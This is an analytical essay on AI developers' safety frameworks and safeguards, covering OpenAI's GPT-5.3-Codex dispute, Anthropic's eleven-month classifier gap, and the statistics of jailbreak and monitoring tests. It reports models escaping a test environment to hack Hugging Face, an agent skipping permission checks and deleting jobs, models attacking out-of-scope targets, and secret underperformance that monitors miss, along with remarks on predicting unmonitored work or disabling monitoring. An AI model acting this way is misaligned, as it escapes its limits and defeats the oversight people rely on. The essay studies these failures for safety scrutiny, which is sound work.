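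The public announcement is the most useful of OpenAI's conditions for outsiders, since it should at least reveal that the standard has changed. It is harder to tell exactly what the standard requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, judged the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

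### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of breaking its framework without changing it or invoking its exception for rivals. The argument began with the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published on 5 February. The card covers a new coding model, the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex in the higher tier because it could not rule out that the model had reached it. The model was the first to pass the warning score on all three of OpenAI's tests, which covered professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and complete attacks on simulated networks. In the network test it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. But the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a real target, and the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios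 in a separate test by Irregular, an outside security company.

The dispute was about one requirement for such a model, that it have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The framework lists the risk and the safeguards in separate columns of a table. In the risk column, OpenAI warns that a model might get around its sandboxes and monitoring if it has High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment but does not mention autonomy.

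OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had recently realised this wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex did. It also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

OpenAI had one relevant measure running. For five months it had monitored its staff's use of Codex models through the standard tools. But this happened after the fact, so it couldn't stop a harmful action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use.

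The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had not implemented safeguards its own framework required, and had therefore broken a new California law that obliges large developers to follow their published frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company said that substitute tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

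Neither Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, nor the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, found the wording ambiguous. The critics' reading fits the text better because the sentence that states the requirement has no autonomy condition. OpenAI's reading is still possible because the only risk in the table that clearly calls for this safeguard includes that condition.

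Mowshowitz also argued, regardless of the wording, that OpenAI should have assumed the model had long-range autonomy because it could not confidently rule it out. OpenAI had used the same reasoning for cybersecurity, where it treated the model as High because it could not rule that out. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

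OpenAI could have relied on the model's lack of autonomy even under the critics' reading. Its framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments a company can use to show it is safe from a misaligned model. But OpenAI would have had to make that argument in a Safeguards Report, with evidence good enough for the High standard. Because it treated autonomy as a condition for the requirement, it only had to say that it had not seen that capability. The practical disagreement was therefore largely about the burden of proof, and the lack of a test for autonomy mattered more than the words "in conjunction with".

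Mowshowitz also found it awkward that OpenAI faced the accusation partly because it had written a fairly demanding framework and had been open about not meeting part of it. A company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to criticize.

The dispute returned in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. After the incident, OpenAI could no longer easily use its February explanation for its newer models, which it also treated as at least High, though this doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months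 earlier.

Several critics thought the models had reached the Critical tier, which should have led OpenAI to halt their development. Johnston agreed but noticed another possible loophole in the wording. One definition of Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the tier but promised a technical report after its review. It first rated a model Critical that September.

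No official ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and other states' attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August about the July incident. That incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

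Outsiders could read both of the documents at issue in the OpenAI case, but they had less information in a dispute with Google that began the same month. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought meaningful new capabilities. On 12 February it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, though only Google knew which model it used. If so, people used the newer model for seven days while Google cited Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations.

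## Safeguards found missing or in place in 2025 and 2026

In the Deep Think dispute, only Google knew which model its customers were using. The public likewise relies mostly on developers' own accounts to learn whether a safeguard is running. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each admitted that important safeguards had not been running on part of their work. Both companies have also put strong safeguards in place before they were sure a model needed them.

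### The protections Anthropic switched on in May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, Anthropic was not certain that the model had reached the capability threshold that called for them. It applied the safeguards anyway, despite the incentive to find that a model falls short of the threshold.

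The protections included classifiers that block content, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy* reports that Anthropic credits its policy with speeding up the classifiers' development. The timing is consistent with that claim, since the classifiers were working seven months after the company published its plans for them.

Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, had crossed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for new weapons. It still introduced protective measures for both, so an outsider who knew only the model's tier would have underestimated its safeguards.

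Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. McPhillips, reporting for CNN, writes that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use. In the five biological cases that Anthropic described in detail, users got past some of its safeguards before it caught them, by evading its regional blocks and disguising the purpose of their research.

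Only one of the misuse cases in the September report involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Stricter safeguards on those models may be the reason, but Mythos 5 is also available only by invitation, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

The most serious known failure of Anthropic's classifiers began in May 2025, the month it introduced them, and lasted until April 2026. During that time, the blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where outside vendors' workers converse with its models and judge the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August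 2026, in its second risk report.

The vendors had vetted these workers, but Anthropic had not. It wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the people with basic technical training covered by its threshold for known weapons. The vast majority of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic said in a footnote that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. A job in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, would have given them the access they needed.

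One setting disabled both the safeguard and its alarm, so the gap did not show up in the logs. The vendors' traffic carried a marker that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The marker switched off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording dangerous exchanges or passing them to reviewers. Anyone who searched the logs for warnings from these platforms would have found none, as if all 50,000 people had asked only harmless questions. Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations, but nobody had a reason to reread them. A test from a vendor's account, using one question that the classifiers were known to block, would have exposed the problem.

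Anthropic's public description of its safeguards did not indicate this. Anthropic wrote that, to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, it used "real-time classifier guards trained to block uses of concern." It also said that it used more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks and let some users work with models that these classifiers did not restrict.

Nobody has shown that the first statement was untrue of Anthropic's public products, and readers of the last one were told to expect exceptions. But a technical setting had exempted 50,000 people whom Anthropic had not screened, whereas readers would naturally assume that someone at the company had decided to trust each exempt user. Anthropic published version 3 of its policy in February 2026, while the gap was still open. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that version provided for the ASL-3 protections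 to keep applying to Anthropic's models "across the board".

There is no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since it had not noticed the gap either. Its staff had built the classifiers and were running them on other traffic but had not checked their coverage, so an employee could have sincerely described them as implemented.

### The later review and the corrected rating

To find out whether anyone exploited the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Red-teaming exercises accounted for 378 of the other 440, which left 62 transcripts.

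Anthropic's staff then read those 62 and 30 randomly selected red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse of a worrying kind, but a handful of the conversations were potentially "dual-use", meaning that the information could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

That is reassuring, particularly because the review covered every message. However, staff read transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so they could learn about its false alarms but little about what it missed. The review also treated red-teaming as an innocent explanation, although Anthropic had named a red-teaming job as a route an attacker could use. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts came from someone with bad intentions, and staff drew their 30 from those 378, the chance that their sample included none of the five was about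 66%.

Anthropic also based its conclusion partly on most of the conversations being short. According to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) agrees that sustained use is probably more dangerous, but argues that someone stuck on one problem could gain a lot from a single exchange. Short conversations can also add up to sustained use. The platforms' users averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so many must have returned repeatedly.

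The gap also led Anthropic to revise a published rating. In its first risk report, in February 2026, it had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low", but it now says the risk at that time was "low". Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report did include a section of evidence on universal jailbreaks, which work across most of a subject, so Anthropic had examined how people might get through the classifiers but not whether some people never encountered them.

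Anthropic corrected the rating because the gap had left a route open and its discovery suggested to Anthropic an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", not because it had found an attack. thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a great many exchanges. The size of the correction is hard to judge because neither "low" nor "very low" has a strict definition. The original rating estimated residual risk by assuming coverage that nobody had verified, and it stood until August, four months after the gap had closed.

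The August report describes several other failures that went unnoticed, some involving the same platforms. A few contractors used a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and shut off access within 90 minutes.

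In another case, the company had filters to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data, but they were misconfigured and let the transcripts through for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

### OpenAI's models leave their test environment

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and the models were looking for the answers to the test. They also got into accounts on four other services.

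OpenAI deliberately ran this test with fewer safeguards than its customers' models have. It had made the models less likely to refuse, turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, and not enabled its newer protections for models that work for long periods. This was sensible because somebody has to run a model without safeguards to find out whether it has crossed a capability threshold. But the tests used to assign a tier can themselves be dangerous, and the safety of this one depended almost entirely on the isolation of the test environment.

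In September, OpenAI reported that it had tested its production safeguards retrospectively and believed they would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI already had working safeguards in public use but had switched them off for some of the work that most needed them. The finding comes from OpenAI's own reconstruction, which can't show what else the models might have tried.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw that models in testing were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool correctly flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to AI agents moving through OpenAI's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

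When the models later broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI did not know for a week. In its July announcement, OpenAI said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but did not mention the delay. It disclosed the delay in late August in its technical report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI's team got in touch.

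### Monitoring the highest-ranked work first

OpenAI later said it had concentrated its monitoring on frontier models that its staff used internally and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. It called these "the highest-risk workloads" because they can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. It did not monitor all the other work in which models used tools.

OpenAI has not said outright whether its monitoring left out the July evaluation. The kind of monitoring that reads a model's reasoning and actions probably did, since an evaluation is neither a training run nor an ordinary internal use of a model. OpenAI also wrote in July that the incident pointed to a need for stronger monitoring during internal testing, and in August it began to require monitoring for every evaluation with tools that involves a model at least as capable as Sol. But OpenAI described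 its earlier monitoring only as "especially focused" on the top-ranked work, so it may have covered other work too, and the June alert shows that at least one security tool was monitoring the network.

By OpenAI's own criteria, the evaluation should have ranked high because it gave tools to very capable models that were less likely than usual to refuse. OpenAI most likely ranked it lower because it considered the test environment highly isolated. If so, the company assumed one safeguard would work when it decided where to put another, and both failed when the models got out.

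Anthropic's safeguards had a similar gap. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations, after someone had mistakenly left a third party's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally only used software to review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

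The earliest of the three incidents happened in April 2026, and Anthropic did not detect it for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the company began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have found the incidents.

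Anthropic's risk report gives unusually exact figures for how much of the company's internal activity its offline monitors read. The security blogger's post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* sets them out.

| Internal activity | Share the monitors read |
|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent tools | All of it, without the prompts |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5%, without the prompts |
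| Actions by common coding agents that could have a real impact | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

These rates are highest for the work that Anthropic considers most likely to do damage. The same blogger writes that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all happened in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%. (This rating, which covers models acting against their developers' intentions, is separate from the one for biological weapons but also rose from "very low" to "low".) If each of an agent's steps has an independent 0.2% chance of being read by a monitor, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of 100 harmful steps is about 18%. At 25%, the chance that it reads at least one of ten harmful steps is 94%. The monitor would still have to recognise the step as harmful.

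A fixed ranking also creates a problem if the model is trying to avoid detection. Anthropic acknowledges that a model sufficiently aware of its situation could in principle predict some uses the monitors don't cover, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. thezvi would give every output at least a small random chance of review, so that a model could never be sure it was unwatched. Anthropic's 0.02% sample comes close to this but is inconsistent, and the company excludes some non-coding work.

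Some of the unmonitored work was also sensitive. In one case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that could act without asking for permission, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. People found out because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks.

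Companies have a reason to rank work by risk before monitoring it, because monitoring takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. At that rate, monitoring only the riskiest quarter of a company's work would add 5% to the computing power it uses to run models, compared with 20% for monitoring everything. But the evaluations at both companies show the drawback of monitoring less. A company learns little about the work it ranked lower, so it has little chance of discovering that the ranking was wrong.

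### What OpenAI did about Astra

In early August 2026, while OpenAI was still investigating the Hugging Face incident, tests of its next model, Astra, showed large advances in coding and cyberattacks. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical tier in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls described earlier, and it extended its monitoring of Astra's actions as an agent to cover training and evaluations. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

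Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The delay is strong evidence that a risk tier can affect what a company does, since OpenAI acted on the possibility of a Critical rating without waiting for proof.

Not all of the slowdown was due to the tier. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, including some of Astra's training, while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. Immediately after the incident, it had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The suspected Critical rating led to further restrictions on Astra. According to Axios'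 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, but nobody can say how much the company would have paused without it.

The new monitoring uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a short unit of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat a safeguard. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, safety, security and research staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

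That last rule, which makes doubt a reason to stop, addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when staff looked at an alert and let the evaluation continue. The rule is useful only if staff don't dismiss alerts too easily, which has also been a problem at Anthropic. Automated monitors there flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

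On 18 August, many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was Critical. Someone who followed only the published tier would therefore have seen the highest rating appear after OpenAI had begun to lift some of the pauses.

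OpenAI also restricted what most users could do with Astra. It planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities first, then expand access through a programme for defensive work. The model would refuse more kinds of requests from accounts OpenAI considered risky. The monitoring system could pause or stop a user's task if it detected a possible unauthorised action.

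Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged these restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies to fix their own security weaknesses. OpenAI warned that the checks might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Refusals and interruptions give outsiders some evidence that a safeguard is running, because customers notice them. Outsiders have no comparable way to confirm which training jobs OpenAI paused or how much computing power it used for monitoring.

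### What companies choose to disclose

OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face incident secret, because the victim had detected the intrusion and announced it. But the public would probably never have heard of the gap in Anthropic's classifiers if Anthropic had not disclosed it, since no outside victim had come forward and Anthropic had found no clear misuse. The incidents that become public therefore tend to be those that visibly damaged someone else and those that a company decides to admit.

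A company also has to find a failure before it can disclose it. Anthropic found its three evaluation incidents because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search. A developer that never searches will have nothing to report, so its record will look cleaner than Anthropic's. In August 2026, The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The rivals may have had no such gaps, not found them, or chosen not to disclose them. Anthropic says it discloses these failures partly so that other developers will check for the same ones.

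Counting disclosed failures is therefore a poor way to compare companies, and it would make the more candid ones look worse. The cases are more useful as evidence that a particular kind of failure can happen. Anthropic's gap shows that a developer can publish a standard, build the classifier it requires, describe it as implemented, and still fail to run it on 133 million exchanges, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

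Anthropic's admission of an eleven-month failure is credible because the company had little reason to invent something so embarrassing. It had more to gain from concluding that no one had exploited the gap, just as OpenAI had more to gain from concluding that its ordinary safeguards would have stopped the July break-in. Both conclusions may well be correct, but they need more outside support than the companies' admissions do.

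OpenAI's technical report is candid but leaves out some of the most useful details. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the report, complains that it contains essentially none of the models' or employees' reasoning. About the June alert, readers therefore know that staff let the evaluation continue but can't judge why.

Anthropic had Mythos 5 review part of its draft report, with access to internal documents, messages and code. The 24-minute review found the section largely faithful to what the company knew, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism. The check was not independent, because Anthropic made the reviewer and chose what it could see, a conflict of interest that the review itself noted. thezvi was moderately reassured by the report as a whole, on the assumption that Anthropic had not silently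 left out the worst of it. The review gives some reason to question that assumption. Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that the review rated among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and the review suggested that the company could have published a less specific version.

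## What tests of safeguards show

A test can measure how much harm a safeguard stops where it runs. This gives the effectiveness term in the residual-risk formula, but the coverage term needs other evidence. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, had no effect on the 133 million exchanges they weren't run on.

### How a safeguard test works

A tester must first define a specific harm, because "misuse" is too vague to score. One usable definition might be an answer that would materially help someone make a known biological weapon. The tester then collects attempts to get such an answer, runs them with the safeguard off and then on, and compares how often they succeed.

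Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares jailbreak success rates with and without the company's first blocking classifiers. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers on, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Interpreting the 4.4% requires the unguarded rate, because a filter that did nothing would have produced almost the same result if the model alone had already refused 95% of the attempts.

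A filter that blocked every request would get a perfect score on this test, so the tester also needs to include harmless requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's Astra with both harmful and harmless requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. Out of 100,000 harmless requests like those in the test, Astra would refuse 4,700 and Sol 1,000. Whether the extra protection justifies the extra refusals depends on how many dangerous requests arrive and what they could lead to, which the test doesn't measure.

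The safeguards hinder security researchers more. To decide which flaws to fix first, researchers often need to show that an attacker could exploit a flaw. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted users in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. The standard safeguards therefore block nearly all of this work, and defenders can do it with Astra only if OpenAI has vetted them.

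### Tests of the model's own behaviour

A dangerous request can fail because the model has learned to refuse it or because a filter around the model blocks it. OpenAI's two best results for Astra concern the model's own behaviour.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber misuse tests (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). The gap is too large to be chance, but the choice of prompts may explain some of it. OpenAI had other models write prompts designed to get past its earlier models, so Sol faced attacks aimed at weaknesses it was likely to have. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise one attacker's style. Even so, the difference between the scores probably overstates how much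 better Astra would do against new attacks.

An attacker can also try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI ran a stricter test in which the attacker adjusts its approach during a conversation and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

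The other result comes from a test that OpenAI designed after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took the hardest problems from the hacking benchmark involved in that incident and planted decoy targets nearby, outside the assigned task. Sol attacked the decoys in about 56% of runs, and in 59.6% when OpenAI later ran an updated version of the test. Astra never attacked them in either version. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were not blocking anything during the test, so Astra's restraint came from the model itself. But OpenAI warns that two planted services in a set of unusually hard puzzles provide limited evidence about other situations.

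A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, supports that warning. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Astra did fairly poorly, despite its perfect record on another test of staying within bounds. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), it went outside the exercise and attacked other targets, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did this in only 2 of 500 runs.

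Both results are hard to interpret because Astra often suspects that it is in a test. AISI could not tell how far this explained the attacks, which might be less likely if Astra took the setting to be real. Suspecting a test could equally make a model behave better than usual. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found references to being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in about half of the samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

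A developer can also limit what a model knows by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. A fair test of this safeguard would compare versions trained with and without the material and measure their ability rather than their willingness to help. Some of the lost ability might also have been useful to defenders.

The method has a clear advantage when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run a copy on hardware without the developer's filters, but every copy still lacks whatever the model didn't learn, unless someone trains it further.

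### Tests of the filters around the model

Astra's 91.5% doesn't measure how well OpenAI's filters work, because they were off during the test. The filters could make the complete system much safer than the model alone, but could also have faults that a test of the model would not reveal.

OpenAI tested one of these outer safeguards, the monitoring system that looks for a model acting against its user's intentions, by telling Astra to misbehave. When researchers instructed it to attack the decoys, a monitor that read its reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. They also told Astra to do badly on programming tasks on purpose and hide it. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught 2.1% of those cases, and fewer than half when the researchers did not ask Astra to hide what it was doing.

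The difference probably arises because a break-in leaves incriminating actions behind, while deliberately poor work looks much like an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. This matters especially for risk tiers because developers assign them by testing what a model can do. Saying that a monitor "works" is therefore not very useful without specifying which harm it works against.

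### How much expert effort a safeguard withstands

A fixed set of prompts tests how well a safeguard handles existing attacks. Developers and governments also give experts time to look for new attacks, to find out how hard they are to invent. The experts mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse for different questions.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that the second took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. The time required rose from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). Every system AISI tested remained vulnerable.

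The improvement is also narrow. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the gains to developers' effort and investment, not to the models' growing ability. The difference between the two times therefore partly reflects which harms the developer ranked highest. A reader who saw only the biology figure would greatly overestimate how well the model was protected against other misuse.

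Cybersecurity safeguards have lasted for similar lengths of time. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Before releasing the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found some in every round of testing before the launch, a few within hours, according to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's findings. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar methods.

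Astra did better. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though OpenAI showed them which layer of its safeguards had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users don't get to see. OpenAI did find new jailbreaks in its own searches, using access to the model's private reasoning, and then took measures against them.

Anthropic continuously tests its safeguards through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which asks participants to find universal jailbreaks that defeat the classifiers on its deployed models. Anthropic says that its first classifiers, the 4.4% version, "came close" to preventing such jailbreaks. That is a strong result, but it also means Anthropic acknowledges that they did not prevent all of them.

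A safeguard that takes six hours of expert work to break would deter a curious amateur but hardly hinder a well-funded group. If the person who finds a universal jailbreak shares it, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer notices and blocks it. How fast a developer responds may therefore matter as much as how long its safeguards held out.

### What a run of clean tests proves

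Suppose a safeguard stops every attack in a test. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because the tester may have been lucky. If the safeguard fails with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

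(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean tests, a failure rate of 1% is still plausible. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the tester needs 3,000 clean tests.

Even if the limit is correct, an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. The last column of this table assumes that the safeguard fails at the highest plausible rate and that the attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts.

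| Clean tests in a row | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance that the attacker succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

Developers restrict or ban suspicious accounts partly because attackers can keep trying until a safeguard fails. If a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts and the developer bans an account after ten, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting through before losing the account.

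Attempts in a real test are often not independent. OpenAI tested "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, by having an automated attacker send them emails meant to provoke unauthorised actions. None of its 2,638 attempts succeeded. If they were independent, the failure rate would be below about 0.11%. But the attempts came in 100 chains, and within each chain the attacker kept revising a single email. If each chain counts as one test, the limit rises to 3%. The chain is arguably the better unit, because a real attacker would also revise an approach that had failed.

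More basically, the 3/*n* rule assumes that future attacks will resemble the tests, but attackers adapt. Suppose one in every 10,000 ways of making a dangerous request gets past a filter. A tester who picks 300 ways at random will find no failures 97% of the time, and can correctly report a failure rate below 1% for requests picked that way. An attacker who finds a way that works can keep using it, which makes the filter's failure rate against that attacker 100%.

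Searching for universal jailbreaks no longer needs much human labour. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces them against the best-defended systems. A developer can respond by testing against attackers that adapt, as OpenAI did with its chains of emails, but the result applies only to attackers about as good as the one in the test.

### Which version the tester tested

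A test result describes one configuration on one date. After AISI found its jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how effective the final version was. The public learned only that an earlier version had failed and that OpenAI had changed it.

A safeguard can also work differently from one product to another. OpenAI does not run its misalignment monitor on Astra in one of its older developer interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. The monitor can send an alert for some requests through a newer interface, but it can't link those requests or pause the work automatically. A test in ChatGPT, where the monitor can stop a task, would not show how it performs in either of those cases.

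Gaps in a classifier's coverage can let through more harm than its errors do. If harm is spread evenly across activity, a classifier that stops 95% of harm where it runs, but runs on only 90% of activity, leaves 14.5% of the harm. Improving the classifier to stop 99% would reduce this to 10.9%, while running the original classifier everywhere would reduce it to 5%. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it assessed its classifiers through bug bounties and other red-teaming. Those tests could have continued throughout the eleven-month gap without revealing it.

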